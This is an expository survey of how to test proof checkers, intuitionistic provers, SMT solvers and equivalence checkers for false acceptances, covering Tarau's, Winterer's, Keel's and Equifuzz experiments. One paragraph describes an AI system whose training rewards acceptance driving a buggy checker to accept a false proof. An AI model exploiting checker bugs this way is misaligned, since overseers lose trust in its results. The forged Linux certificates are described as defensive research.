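Peirce's law is a known-bad test only for some logics, because it is provable in classical logic. Assume (A → B) → A. If A is true, we are done. If A is false, then A → B is true, so the assumption gives A. This proof relies on A being either true or false, which follows from Lean's classical axioms. A Lean kernel should accept a proof of Peirce's law that cites those axioms, so a tester who counted this as a false acceptance would be wrong.

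Selinger shows that adding Peirce's law to intuitionistic logic gives exactly classical logic. A term whose type is Peirce's law is a control operator, which can abandon a computation halfway and return a result, much as exceptions do in ordinary languages. A checker for a language with such an operator should accept Peirce's law too.

Known-good pairs can therefore be reused in a stronger logic such as Lean's, which includes the three rules of the simply typed lambda calculus, but known-bad formulas remain bad there only if their truth tables have a false row.

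### From one false theorem to False

If a kernel accepts even one of these formulas, the consequences are severe. Suppose a kernel like Lean's accepts a proof that A → B holds for all propositions A and B. Substituting True for A and False for B gives a proof of True → False. True has a trivial proof, and applying True → False to it gives a proof of False.

The same argument works for any formula with a false row. Replace each atom with True or False, as in that row. Every part of the formula now has either a proof or a refutation, meaning a proof that it implies False, and we can build these by following the truth table:

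- An implication has a proof if its conclusion has a proof or its premise has a refutation.
- An implication has a refutation if its premise has a proof and its conclusion has a refutation.

The whole formula is false in the chosen row, so it has a refutation. But the kernel has also accepted a proof of it, and the proof and refutation together prove False. All the added steps are valid, even in intuitionistic logic, so the only error is that the kernel accepted the original proof.

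Not every false acceptance leads to False in this way. Peirce's law is true in every row of its truth table, so a kernel that wrongly accepted it without axioms would be classical but not contradictory. Accepting K as a proof of A → (B → B) does no immediate harm because the formula is a theorem, although a checker with this bug may make worse mistakes. The argument also depends on quantifying over propositions. In a purely propositional prover, A and B are fixed, unspecified statements, so accepting A → B does not make every other formula provable.

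So even this tiny logic can expose a disastrous error in a kernel. Tarau's list of formulas with eight arrows alone includes 24,025,018 unprovable ones. To test a kernel with them, however, the tester has to pair each formula with a term, and the kernel might wrongly accept any of infinitely many terms.

### A million passes

Suppose a tester draws known-bad inputs at random and the program correctly rejects all of them. If the program is wrong about a fraction p of such inputs, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

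(1 − p)^n.

The chance of n passes with no failures falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. After such a run, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is only an upper limit. Likewise, a perfect checker that has passed a thousand tests still gets an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate.

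After a million passes, the limit is three failures per million inputs, which is compatible with 30 false acceptances among the next ten million. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion passes.

A test counts towards n only if it could reveal the kind of error being measured. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. A million known-good tests limit the rate of false rejections to three in a million, but they put no limit on the rate of false acceptances because they cannot reveal any.

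The limit is also an average over all inputs of the kind tested, and most random formulas are easy. The rule applies to subgroups too, but n is then the number of tests in the subgroup. Lescanne's samples of random formulas with 100 leaves give a rough idea of what a million tests of a prover would contain.

| Formulas | Expected number in a million | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
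| All | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Not settled by the two simplest checks | 44,700 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Harder theorems and purely classical ones | 1,300 | 1 in 430 |

A prover that passes a million tests could therefore still get one in every 430 of the hardest formulas wrong. For kinds of formulas that never appear in the sample, the tests put no limit on the error rate.

If a prover gives the right answer for all 1,776,060 formulas with seven arrows, and always gives the same answer for the same formula, we know without statistics that it makes no mistakes on formulas of that size. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about surveys. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is much better evidence of a city without burglaries than if 10% do. But formulas can be any size, so even a complete list of the small ones is a negligible share of all formulas. Tarau writes that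 exhaustive testing leaves no path unexplored, which is true of the paths that formulas of the tested size can reach, but larger formulas may reach others.

### When someone else picks the input

The 3/n limit applies to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the tests. It doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an adversary, who can use a bad input, however rare, if the adversary can find one.

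Imagine a checker that stores the types of a proof's variables in a table with 256 rows. When the table is full, it starts again at the first row, and it never restores what it has overwritten. The checker works perfectly on terms with up to 256 nested λs. Now let L be the formula B → B → … → B with 255 assumptions, which is easy to prove, and consider

A → ((L → (B → C)) → C).

An attacker submits the proof λx.λf.f M x, where M is a proof of L made of 255 nested λs. The checker stores A, the type of x, in the first row and the type of f in the second. While it checks M, it fills the remaining 254 rows and then overwrites the first with B, the type of M's last variable. When it gets to the final x, it finds B in the first row, which is the type required for f's second argument, and accepts the proof. But the formula is false when A is true and B and C are false. In a kernel that can quantify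 over propositions, the attacker could turn it into a proof of False.

This term has size 261. Bendkowski and colleagues could sample typed terms only up to about size 140, so even a trillion tests with such terms would have missed the bug. Their sampler produces far larger terms when it ignores types, but the checker would almost certainly reject a large random term because of its many other type errors. A tester who knew about the table could write the right test in a minute. Real kernels also contain a lot of code, such as the rules for datatypes, that formulas made of atoms and arrows cannot exercise.

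An AI system can have the same effect as this attacker without intending any harm. Suppose it is trying to prove an unprovable statement, and the checker wrongly accepts one in ten million of its attempts. A million passed tests could easily have missed this rate, even if the tests had been drawn from the system's own attempts. After ten million attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted at least one false proof is about 63%. Training that rewards acceptance would raise this chance further.

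### Running a proof instead of checking its type

A tester can also find typing errors without a type checker. In *Program Testing and the Meaning Explanations of Intuitionistic Type Theory*, Dybjer proposes testing a claim about a term's type by running the term. He works in the logician Per Martin-Löf's type theory, which extends the lambda calculus with natural numbers, equations and types that depend on terms.

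To test whether a term is a natural number, we run it. If the result is 0, the test succeeds. If the result is the successor of another term, we test that term the same way. Any other result refutes the claim. To test whether a term is a function from numbers to numbers, we generate numbers, apply the function to them and test the results. Dybjer follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating such claims as conjectures. Tests can refute or corroborate them but never establish them, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. He stresses that testing here does not mean running the type-checking algorithm.

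Running the terms that a checker accepts gives testers an oracle that shares no code with the checker. For example, (λx.x x) (λx.x x) turns into itself after one computation step, so it runs forever. Every computation with a simply typed term ends, so if a checker gives this term a simple type, the loop shows that the checker is wrong. A supposed proof of 0 = 1 would also fail. It must compute to r, the only basic proof of an equation, and if it does, the test then compares 0 with 1 and finds that they differ.

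Dybjer also notes that when someone else supplies the input for testing a function, it might not have the type it should. He asks, "What if it came from a malicious hacker?" His solution is for testers to generate their own inputs. The user of a proof checker cannot do this, because they have to judge proofs that others supply.

The method helps less with the logics of today's proof assistants. For the Calculus of Constructions, on which Rocq's logic builds, Dybjer's testing procedure is identical to the type-checking algorithm, so it can't serve as an independent oracle for that algorithm. He considers the evidence for the algorithm circumstantial. It has passed many tests in practice, but in his view there is no well-founded explanation yet of why it works.

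He also points out that the rules themselves may be wrong, which no comparison between a checker and its rules can detect. Martin-Löf's first version of his theory, from 1971, had a type of all types and turned out to be inconsistent. A proof that all its computations end relied on principles that were also inconsistent. A checker could have followed the 1971 rules perfectly and still accepted a proof of False. In an inconsistent logic every formula is provable, so there are no known-bad formulas to test with.

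### Checking answers instead of programs

Test suites try to establish from a finite number of examples that a program is right in general. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking each answer when the program gives it, an approach called program checking. McConnell and colleagues give the definition. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function f. A checker for P is a randomised program that receives an input x and may run P as often as it likes, on x and on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

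- If P is right about every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P is wrong about x, the checker rejects with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may do either.

The guarantee against wrong answers holds for every x, even one an adversary chose, because the probability comes from the checker's own random choices, which the adversary can't predict. The 3/n limit, by contrast, depends on an assumption about where x came from.

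UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses matrix multiplication as an example. Fast methods for multiplying two matrices A and B are complicated, so programs that use them may have bugs. If a program returns S as the product, the checker picks a random vector r and compares S r with A (B r). If S is correct, the two vectors are always equal. If the matrices are two by two and the program returns 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, the second entries of the two vectors differ by the second entry of r, so the checker misses the error only if that entry is 0. For large matrices, multiplying by a vector a few times is much faster than multiplying the matrices again.

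Some program checkers are more complicated. Blum and Kannan's checker for matrix rank reruns the program on modified inputs, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that such a check may take longer than the original computation. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow complicated checkers but assume these checkers are correct. They prefer programs that return each answer with a certificate that a very simple checker can verify.

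Their first example is a program that checks whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. The program returns such a colouring if one exists, and otherwise returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can verify either certificate without understanding how the program found it. The checker can therefore test the program on every input, even when nobody knew the answer beforehand.

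An intuitionistic prover can likewise return a lambda term for a theorem and a Kripke countermodel for an unprovable formula. A few lines of code can verify either certificate, although some certificates are very long. A verified answer is correct wherever the formula came from and whatever bugs the prover's search has. A kernel protects users from the mistakes of tactics and language models in the same way.

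We then rely entirely on the program that verifies the certificates, so we need a reason to trust it. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes this problem in a computer proof about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list. The researchers had their search program record a certificate for each of about 70 million steps, and a separate Java program rechecked the result in just over six hours. But a sceptic could also doubt the Java program, and any program that checked it, which the researchers call "an endless loop of validations". To end it, they generated a new checker from a machine-checked proof.

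*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) takes a similar approach. One of its authors used to tell doubters that checkers are simple enough to assume correct, and the paper replaces this assumption with proofs about the checkers. The assumption is still reasonable for the few lines of code that check simply typed terms, but much less convincing for the kernel of a system like Lean.

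## Experiments on intuitionistic provers

Tarau used his generators to develop small, fast provers. He started with a program that follows a published set of rules almost word for word, changed it in small steps to make it faster, and used the tests to check that each new version still gave the right answers. He also tested provers by other people and found a bug in one of the best.

### Four rules that always finish

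A prover for this logic can easily loop. Under Gerhard Gentzen's original rules, to use an assumption A → B the prover must first prove A, and it keeps A → B while doing so. If the goal is already A, the prover faces the same problem again and can repeat the step forever. But it can't delete A → B after using it, because some proofs use an assumption twice.

Roy Dyckhoff solved this problem in 1992 with a calculus called LJT, whose central idea goes back to work by Vorob'ev in the 1950s. For formulas made only of atoms and arrows, LJT has four rules. To prove what is in the middle column of the table, it is enough to prove everything in the right-hand column. Γ stands for any other assumptions, and G for any goal.

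| Rule | To prove | Prove instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ, A ⊢ A | Nothing, the goal is an assumption |
| 2 | Γ ⊢ A → B | Γ, A ⊢ B |
| 3 | Γ, A → B, A ⊢ G, where A is an atom | Γ, B, A ⊢ G |
| 4 | Γ, (C → D) → B ⊢ G | Γ, D → B ⊢ C → D, and also Γ, B ⊢ G |

Rule 3 replaces A → B with B when A is already available, which loses no information. Rule 4 applies to assumptions of the form (C → D) → B. To use such an assumption, we have to prove C → D, which we do by assuming C. Given C, the formulas C → D and D are equivalent, so Rule 4 can replace (C → D) → B with the shorter formula D → B.

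The shortest proof of ((((A → B) → A) → A) → B) → B as a lambda term uses its assumption twice. Rule 2 makes B the goal and (((A → B) → A) → A) → B the assumption. Rule 4 replaces this assumption with A → B and requires a proof of ((A → B) → A) → A. This is Peirce's law, which has no intuitionistic proof on its own but is provable from A → B. To prove it, we assume (A → B) → A and apply rule 4 again. The rule requires A → B, which we have, and then lets us assume A, which is the goal. A prover that deleted the original assumption without adding A → B would have to prove Peirce's law without assumptions, and would wrongly reject the theorem.

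The search always ends because every rule that leaves something to prove removes at least one formula and adds only formulas with fewer arrows than the one they replace. In rule 4, for example, D → B and the new goal C → D replace (C → D) → B, and both have fewer arrows. The number of formulas may grow for a while, but these replacements can't continue forever. A prover that follows the rules correctly therefore returns yes or no for every formula, if it has enough time and memory.

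### The tests and the reference prover

Tarau's first prover, lprove, translates the four rules into about a dozen lines of Prolog. It takes a shortcut in rule 4. Once it has proved C → D, it commits to the assumption (C → D) → B and never tries another. This is safe because B is at least as strong as that assumption, so if B doesn't lead to the goal, the original assumption doesn't either. The same shortcut in a slightly different place could make the prover miss theorems.

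To look for false rejections, he ran lprove and all the provers he derived from it on the types of all typable normal forms up to size 15, about 4.5 million proofs. To look for false acceptances, he ran them on every formula with up to seven arrows, about 1.9 million formulas, of which nearly 1.5 million are unprovable.

The formulas in the first test are known to be theorems because they come from typed lambda terms. The second test needed a reference prover, and it uses Dyckhoff's own Prolog program, which is about 400 lines long and uses many heuristics. The test program runs both provers on each formula. It prints "wrong success" if only the new prover succeeds, "wrong failure" if only Dyckhoff's succeeds, and nothing if they agree. On the 115,764 formulas with six arrows, lprove and Dyckhoff's prover never disagreed.

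These labels describe every disagreement as an error in the new prover. If Dyckhoff's prover missed a theorem, the test program would print "wrong success" for a correct proof, and somebody would have to check by hand which prover was right.

Tarau (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing Techniques for Propositional Intuitionistic Theorem Provers*, adds a check that does not depend on another intuitionistic prover. By Glivenko's theorem, a propositional formula is provable in classical logic exactly when its double negation is provable in intuitionistic logic. An intuitionistic prover can therefore test whether a formula is classically provable by trying to prove its double negation. Tarau compared one of his provers, used in this way, with a classical prover by Melvin Fitting and found no disagreement on formulas of size 7. When he left out the double negation, the provers disagreed on classical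 theorems that have no intuitionistic proof, as they should.

Classical provability is easy to confirm with truth tables, so this oracle is highly reliable. But it can't detect a supposedly intuitionistic prover that is classical, because such a prover would agree with Fitting's on every formula and would wrongly accept Peirce's law.

### From an hour to two minutes

The fastest of the new provers, hprove, rewrites each formula as a conclusion with a list of premises. When its goal is an atom, it first searches for an assumption that ends in that atom, and fails if there is none. Tarau timed his provers on all theorems from proofs of size 16 together with all formulas with eight arrows. The original lprove took 3,221 seconds and hprove took 121.

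At size 15 the difference was much smaller, 36 seconds against 22. Size 16 has only about four times as many proofs as size 15, but lprove took a hundred times as long on its theorems. A small share of the new formulas must have taken most of that time, so the exhaustive lists contain some hard problems among millions of easy ones.

The speed also matters for correctness, because a programmer who can rerun several million tests in half a minute can do so after every change. Changes like early rejection need this testing, because if hprove stopped searching slightly too early, it would run even faster but miss theorems.

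The timings are rough. Tarau's 2018 slides give 1,106 seconds for Dyckhoff's prover at size 15, whereas the later paper gives 121. The slides also report that hprove took about three hours to go through the theorems from more than a billion proofs of size 19.

There is less evidence for larger formulas. The slides report that hprove and Dyckhoff's prover agreed on 100 random formulas of size 50. By the rule of three, that limits their rate of disagreement on such formulas to about 3%, and most of the formulas were probably easy. Some random formulas are very hard. Another of Tarau's provers, bprove, took 37 minutes on one unprovable formula of size 100. A reference prover that slow is of little use for testing on thousands of large formulas. When Tarau ran hprove in parallel on several copies of the same formula, each with its assumptions in a different random order, it rejected the formula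 in less than a second.

### Two provers that are wrong on purpose

A test program that reports no errors may be broken. To rule this out, Tarau wrote two faulty provers and checked that his tests caught them.

The first prover ignores the formula and answers at random, so almost any test reveals that it is faulty. It has a one in 8,192 chance of accepting all 13 theorems generated from proofs of size up to 4. Comparison with Dyckhoff's prover showed that it both rejects theorems and accepts formulas that are not theorems.

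The second, badSolve, is the prover from the previous section that accepts every formula with an arrow in it. When Tarau searched the formulas with six arrows for its false acceptances, the first one on the list was

A → A → A → A → A → A → B,

which is false when A is true and B is false. The complete list would have 88,358 entries, one for every unprovable formula of that size. The 4.5 million known-good tests would not have produced a single one.

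This confirms that the test program can report a false acceptance, but badSolve is so bad that the formula A → B would have been enough to expose it. A more realistic mistake would be a slip in rule 4. Suppose a programmer adds B to the assumptions instead of D → B before trying to prove C → D. Since B is the stronger assumption, the prover still finds every theorem and passes every known-good test. But it now accepts

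((A → B) → B) → B.

The prover assumes (A → B) → B and has to prove A → B. Because of the slip, it already has B as an assumption, so this step and the rest of the proof are trivial. The formula is false when A is true and B is false. It has only three arrows, so testing a complete list of small formulas reveals the slip almost immediately. Many mistakes in a rule show up in small formulas because the rule mentions only a few formulas.

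### Problems written by people

Before generated tests, developers of intuitionistic provers mostly relied on a collection of problems called ILTP. *The ILTP Problem Library for Intuitionistic Logic* describes about 2,800 problems from 24 domains. Most involve "for all" and "there exists", but a separate part contains 274 propositional problems.

The library's developers determined each problem's status by running the available intuitionistic provers on it. The human-written suite therefore also depends on reference provers, and if those provers shared an error, some of the recorded statuses could be wrong. The types of lambda terms don't have this weakness, since each one comes with a proof.

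None of the ILTP problems uses implication alone, so Tarau had to extend his prover to the other connectives before he could try the problems. With a limit of 60 seconds per problem, the extended prover solved 161 problems and made no errors. Dyckhoff's prover solved 175. A third prover, iLeanTAP, which has only 122 lines of code, solved 35 and got three wrong.

Dyckhoff's prover solves 14 more problems than Tarau's because it is faster, probably due to its heuristics. iLeanTAP's three errors are more serious, and show that human-written problems can expose incorrect provers too.

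Time limits can also hide bugs. When Tarau raised the usual limit of 600 seconds and gave the provers 64 or 96 gigabytes of memory, some provers written by other people looped until they crashed, and others filled the memory. Under the usual limit, these provers had just looked slow.

### The bug in fCube

fCube, by Mauro Ferrari, Camillo Fiorentini and Guido Fiorino, is a Prolog prover that gets its speed from techniques for skipping parts of the search. Version 4.1 did better on the ILTP problems than any other prover Tarau tried. It also passed all his tests on formulas up to size 12.

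He then tested it on small theorems that he had disguised with the Mints transformation, which introduces a new atom for each compound part of a formula. One of them was A → B → C → D → A, which is trivial because its conclusion is also its first assumption. With the new atoms P, Q, R and S, the disguised version is

(P → A → Q) → (Q → B → R) → (R → C → S) → (S → D → A) → ((A → Q) → P) → ((B → R) → Q) → ((C → S) → R) → ((D → A) → S) → P.

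fCube failed to find a proof of this formula, although a short one exists. The assumption (A → Q) → P reduces the goal P to A → Q, so we assume A and have to prove Q. In the same way, we assume B and have to prove R, then assume C and have to prove S, and finally assume D and have to prove A, which we have already assumed.

The earlier tests were too small to include this formula, which has 24 arrows. Listing more proofs wouldn't have helped much, because the proof has size 20 as a lambda term and there are more than five billion typable normal forms of that size. Even that list would pair the proof with a more general formula, its principal type, which has unrelated atoms in place of the first four assumptions because the proof never uses them. Those four assumptions make the problem harder, since a prover can wrongly try to use any of them.

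Tarau could tell that fCube was wrong without a reference prover, because fCube proved a formula but gave the opposite answer after the Mints transformation, which preserves provability. This check works for any prover, even on formulas too large for any reference prover to finish. It misses a bug only if the prover gives the same wrong answer before and after the transformation.

He also found failures on disguised versions of formulas with negation and "if and only if", such as ¬(A ↔ (B ↔ ¬(B ↔ A))), and traced them to the same bug. The next version of fCube seems to have fixed it.

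The bug was a failure of completeness, so it could not have led anyone to believe a false theorem, but it would have misled anyone who took fCube's failure to prove a formula as evidence that the formula was unprovable. Newer versions make such errors easier to spot. *fcube* (Ferrari, Fiorentini and Fiorino, 2024) documents version 5.0.1, a port by Paulo Moura with a command that reads a formula and prints a countermodel, which a tester can check.

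### How much the results depend on Dyckhoff's prover

For formulas with up to seven arrows, these tests leave no gaps, provided that Dyckhoff's prover is right about all 1.9 million of them.

There are good reasons to think the reference prover is right. Dyckhoff proved that the LJT rules are sound and complete, and the 4.5 million theorems from lambda terms give an independent check for false rejections. But lprove and its descendants implement the same calculus as the reference prover, so comparing them can reveal a programming mistake in one of the programs, but a flaw in the calculus would affect them all. Dyckhoff's proof makes such a flaw very unlikely for LJT, though it would be a real concern for a logic whose rules nobody has proved correct.

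Using a prover with a very different design as the reference doesn't fully solve this problem. The prover intuit, by Claessen and Rosén, does much of its work with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a classical propositional formula can be made true. Although intuit looks nothing like Dyckhoff's program, Fiorentini, Goré and Graham-Lengrand (2019) showed in *A proof-theoretic perspective on SMT-solving for intuitionistic propositional logic* that it implements a generalised form of LJT's rule for using an implication. Its code is still separate from Dyckhoff's, so intuit would be a good way to catch programming mistakes in his prover.

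The experiments give much less evidence about how well generated formulas find real soundness bugs. The only false acceptances Tarau shows come from the two provers he broke on purpose. The bug in fCube was a false rejection, and the other failures he describes in other people's provers were mostly crashes and endless searches. This may be because soundness bugs are rare in provers like these. Most of their shortcuts skip part of the search, and skipping the wrong part loses proofs without creating false ones. None of these tests gave a program a finished proof to accept or reject, and proof checkers may have different kinds of bugs because they don't search.

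Most later uses of the framework are Tarau's own, including his work with de Paiva on linear logic, and independent researchers don't seem to have repeated the experiments. In one project, he used the extended prover to look for ways of expressing "it is known that" in ordinary intuitionistic logic. The program searched candidate definitions for one under which the prover would accept the theorems of an existing logic of knowledge and reject its non-theorems. A definition could just as easily pass this test because of a mistake in the prover.

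## Experiments on compilers, solvers and certificate checkers

Unlike Tarau, researchers who generate inputs for larger programs have found hundreds of real soundness bugs, including some in tools that chip designers use to approve their designs and in a proof checker written for Linux.

### Random lambda terms for a Haskell compiler

*Testing an Optimising Compiler by Generating Random Lambda Terms* (Pałka, Claessen and colleagues, 2011) reports an early experiment on GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell, using the same kind of terms as Tarau's. GHC's optimiser rewrites programs to make them faster, which should not change what they do. The researchers generated random typed lambda terms, compiled each one with different optimisation settings, and compared how the resulting programs behaved. If two versions of a program behaved differently, at least one was wrong, so the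 researchers could find errors without working out what the program should do.

Their generator starts with a type and searches for a term that has it, whereas Tarau's leaves the type open. Their search applies the typing rules backwards, trying them in random order and backtracking when it gets stuck.

Finding a term of a given type is the inhabitation problem, which is easier here because the context contains ready-made constants, such as numbers and functions on lists. The application rule still caused trouble because, to build a term of type Int as an application M N, the generator has to guess the type of N. If the only useful constant is f : String → Bool → Int, it must guess Bool and then String, and almost any other guess fails to produce a term.

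Pałka and colleagues therefore added a rule that picks a variable or constant and applies it to all the arguments its type requires. Standard proof search does the same when it picks an assumption whose conclusion is the goal. The new rule never applies a λ directly to an argument, as in (λx.x) 1, so they also kept the ordinary application rule.

A test triggered a failure in the optimiser after about 20,000 tests, and software automatically reduced the failing program to a few constructs. The program was known to be well typed, and GHC's type checker had correctly accepted it. Only comparing results across optimisation settings revealed the bug in a later stage of the compiler. This method misses any bug that affects every setting in the same way.

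### Formulas with a built-in answer

An SMT solver decides whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that its variables can take values that make it true. The formula may be about whole numbers, fractions, text or arrays, among other things. The solver should answer "sat" if the formula is satisfiable and "unsat" if it is not.

To prove a claim with a solver, engineers check whether the claim's negation is satisfiable. The answer "unsat" means the claim has no counterexample, so it counts as a proof. A wrong "unsat" is therefore a false acceptance, and any formula known to be satisfiable can serve as a known-bad test. Solver developers also call a wrong "sat" a soundness bug, because some users rely on that answer.

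Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, showed how to combine two easy formulas into a more complicated one whose answer is known. Their first example starts with these two:

- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Both are satisfiable, for instance with x = 2 and y = −1. Now introduce a new variable z, which is meant to equal x + y. Then x is the same as z − y, and y is the same as z − x. Replacing one x and one y in this way gives

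x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1.

The old values and z = 1 make the new formula true, so a solver that answers "unsat" must be wrong. This works for any two satisfiable formulas with no variables in common, because the tester can keep their values and set z to the sum.

Unsatisfiable formulas need more care. "x > 0 and x < 0" is unsatisfiable, and so is "y ≠ y". But the same kind of replacement can produce

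x > 0 and z − y < 0 and z − x ≠ y,

which is true when x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The trouble is that z no longer has to equal x + y. Winterer and colleagues therefore add z = x + y as a further condition. They also join the two original formulas with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both.

Four months of testing Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, led to 57 bug reports. The developers confirmed 45 of the bugs, including 29 soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and five in CVC4). In one case, CVC4 answered "unsat" for a satisfiable formula, which would have amounted to a proof of a false claim. In another, Z3 wrongly answered "sat" for a fused formula, although it did not make this mistake on the two original formulas or on a simple combination of them.

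### Letting two solvers disagree

With two solvers, the tester doesn't have to know the answer in advance, because if one solver answers "sat" and the other "unsat", one of them is wrong. The documentation of the fusion tool, yinyang's *Fusion*, recommends that anyone with several suitable solvers use opfuzz, which changes the operators in existing formulas. The website of the project behind both tools, testsmt, lists 1,664 bugs in Z3, CVC4 and CVC4's successor cvc5, of which 463 are soundness bugs.

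Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, used the language model GPT-4 to keep such tests up to date as solvers gain new features. GPT-4 reads the documentation of a feature and writes a small program that generates formulas using it. If the solvers can't parse some of the formulas, GPT-4 uses the error messages to correct the program. Once4All then tests the solvers without GPT-4. It takes formulas that triggered bugs in the past, removes some of their parts, and fills the gaps with newly generated formulas.

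When Z3 and cvc5 disagree, Once4All takes the values from the solver that returned "sat" and substitutes them into the formula. A true result means the other solver's "unsat" was wrong, while a false result means the first solver returned bad values. The check requires a "sat" result because a bare "unsat" includes no evidence to check, so the bug goes unnoticed if both solvers wrongly return "unsat". For features that only one solver has, Once4All compares different versions of that solver, so it can miss a bug that all of them share.

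Sun and colleagues ran about ten million formulas and reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43. Of the reported bugs, 35 were crashes, six were bad values and four (9%) were soundness bugs. By comparison, 64% of Winterer and colleagues' confirmed bugs were soundness bugs.

The solvers have probably become more reliable, but the two percentages are poor evidence of it. The studies used different methods and tested different features, and crashes are easy to detect because they need no test oracle. Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal proofs about software to random testing, argues that the number of bugs found depends as much on the program and on earlier testing as on how clever the new tests are. Three of the bugs that Once4All found in Z3 had gone undetected for more than six years despite earlier testing. Even Once4All executed less than half of the solvers' lines of code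 in a 24-hour run, partly because the default settings disable many features.

### Sixty-four million damaged certificates

Some solvers can support an "unsat" answer with a certificate, a list of steps that derives a contradiction from the formula. A separate checker can then verify the certificate.

One such checker was written to run inside Linux. Linux lets users load small programs called eBPF programs into the core of the operating system. Before loading a program, Linux analyses it to make sure it can't do anything dangerous, such as writing outside its own memory. The analysis is approximate and rejects some safe programs. A system called BCF lets users get these programs accepted by supplying a certificate. Linux generates a formula stating that a safety check fails, the solver cvc5 proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, and BCF's checker verifies the proof. The person who supplies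 the certificate may be an attacker, so if the checker accepts an invalid proof, it could let a harmful program into the system.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a replacement for BCF's checker, also called Keel, and proves in Lean that it is sound. The two checkers gave nearly the same results on ordinary inputs. Out of 1,588 compiled program files, Linux loaded the same 1,226 with either checker. Out of 1,891 stored certificates, both accepted the same 1,522, and Keel accepted another 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. These tests exposed no false acceptances by BCF's checker.

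Yet BCF's checker had 13 bugs, several of which allowed false proofs. The most basic was that it didn't check two kinds of step and recorded whatever equation the certificate stated for them, even 0 = 1. These made up 7.2% of the steps that the checker processed on the programs from BCF's own evaluation. Keel checks these steps, and it accepted every stored certificate that BCF's checker had accepted, so the equations in those certificates were true. Testing with more certificates of this kind would therefore not have revealed the problem.

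Cai and colleagues randomly mutated valid certificates to look for failures they had not anticipated. They started with about 1,700 certificates and flipped bytes or replaced whole terms, steps and references to earlier terms. In four half-hour runs, they gave about 64 million mutated certificates to both checkers and compared the results step by step. Comparing only the final verdicts would have hidden many bugs, because a checker may accept a false step created by a random change, but the remaining steps will rarely turn that step into a complete refutation.

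A damaged certificate can still be valid, since a change can replace one correct step with another. Comparing BCF's checker with Keel is informative because Keel is known to be sound. If BCF's checker accepts a step that Keel rejects, either BCF's checker is wrong or the step is valid but Keel doesn't support it. Cai and colleagues read these cases by hand to find out which.

Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the 64 million certificates. In BCF's checker, the tests found five of the 13 bugs, including two that no other method had found:

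- One rule sorted the parts of a concatenation, which joins two strings of bits end to end, as if their order didn't matter. The checker therefore accepted that the 8-bit numbers 1 and 0 give the same result when joined in either order, although one result is 256 and the other is 1.
- The code that logs a rejected step could crash while printing it.

The other three were missing checks, which let the checker build meaningless formulas or made it crash. The tests also found two unsound rules that the researchers already knew about, because they had tried and failed to prove the same rules correct for Keel.

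AI tools found more of the bugs than the random tests did. They compared BCF's code with Keel's specification and found nine, three of which the random tests also found. The random tests would probably have found more if they had been run first, because almost any change to an equation in an unchecked step would expose the missing check.

Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step certificate to show how serious a single unsound rule can be. The rule treats multiplication as if numbers could be arbitrarily large, but in 8-bit arithmetic 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The certificate uses the rule to state a false equation and derives a contradiction from it. It never uses the formula it is supposed to refute, so it "refutes" every formula. The researchers also used another unsound rule to forge certificates for two programs. Linux loaded both programs when it used BCF's checker, but rejected the certificates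 when it used Keel.

### Turning a failed proof into a false one

Chip designers often write a program that describes what a circuit should compute, then design the circuit separately. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the program and the circuit always produce the same output. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three commercial equivalence checkers with a tool called Equifuzz.

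Equifuzz generates tests whose correct answers are known. It starts with a constant, such as 42, and adds random operations, such as multiplication or conversion to another number format. The resulting program takes no input, so it always produces the same output. Equifuzz runs the program to find that output, writes a trivial circuit that produces the same value, and runs the checker to see whether it can prove that the program and circuit are equivalent.

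The first run can therefore reveal only a false rejection. But when a checker rejects a pair, it returns a counterexample. Since the program has no inputs, the counterexample gives the value that the checker calculated for the program. Suppose the program computes 1 + 1, and the checker rejects the circuit that outputs 2 because it calculated 5. The tester can then write a circuit that outputs 5 and run the checker again. The checker now "proves" that 1 + 1 = 5, which is a false acceptance. In a real case, a program's correct result was 1, but the checker calculated −1 and then accepted a circuit that outputs −1.

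Pardalos and colleagues found 16 bugs, nine of them soundness bugs. The checkers' developers had confirmed 12 of the 16, including seven soundness bugs, by publication. Six of the nine soundness bugs were found by converting a false rejection in this way. In the other three, a checker accepted a program that was itself invalid. Pardalos and colleagues write that the conversion worked every time, but their table of results includes one false rejection that they could not convert. Donaldson writes more cautiously that conversion is "often possible".

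After Equifuzz had removed everything unnecessary, the programs that triggered these bugs each contained two or three operations. Starting with very large programs didn't help. In 24-hour runs on one checker, programs with three operations produced 176 false rejections, those with 30 produced 789, and those with 300 produced only 17. Nearly all the largest programs made the checker stop with an error, usually because they contained an operation it couldn't handle.

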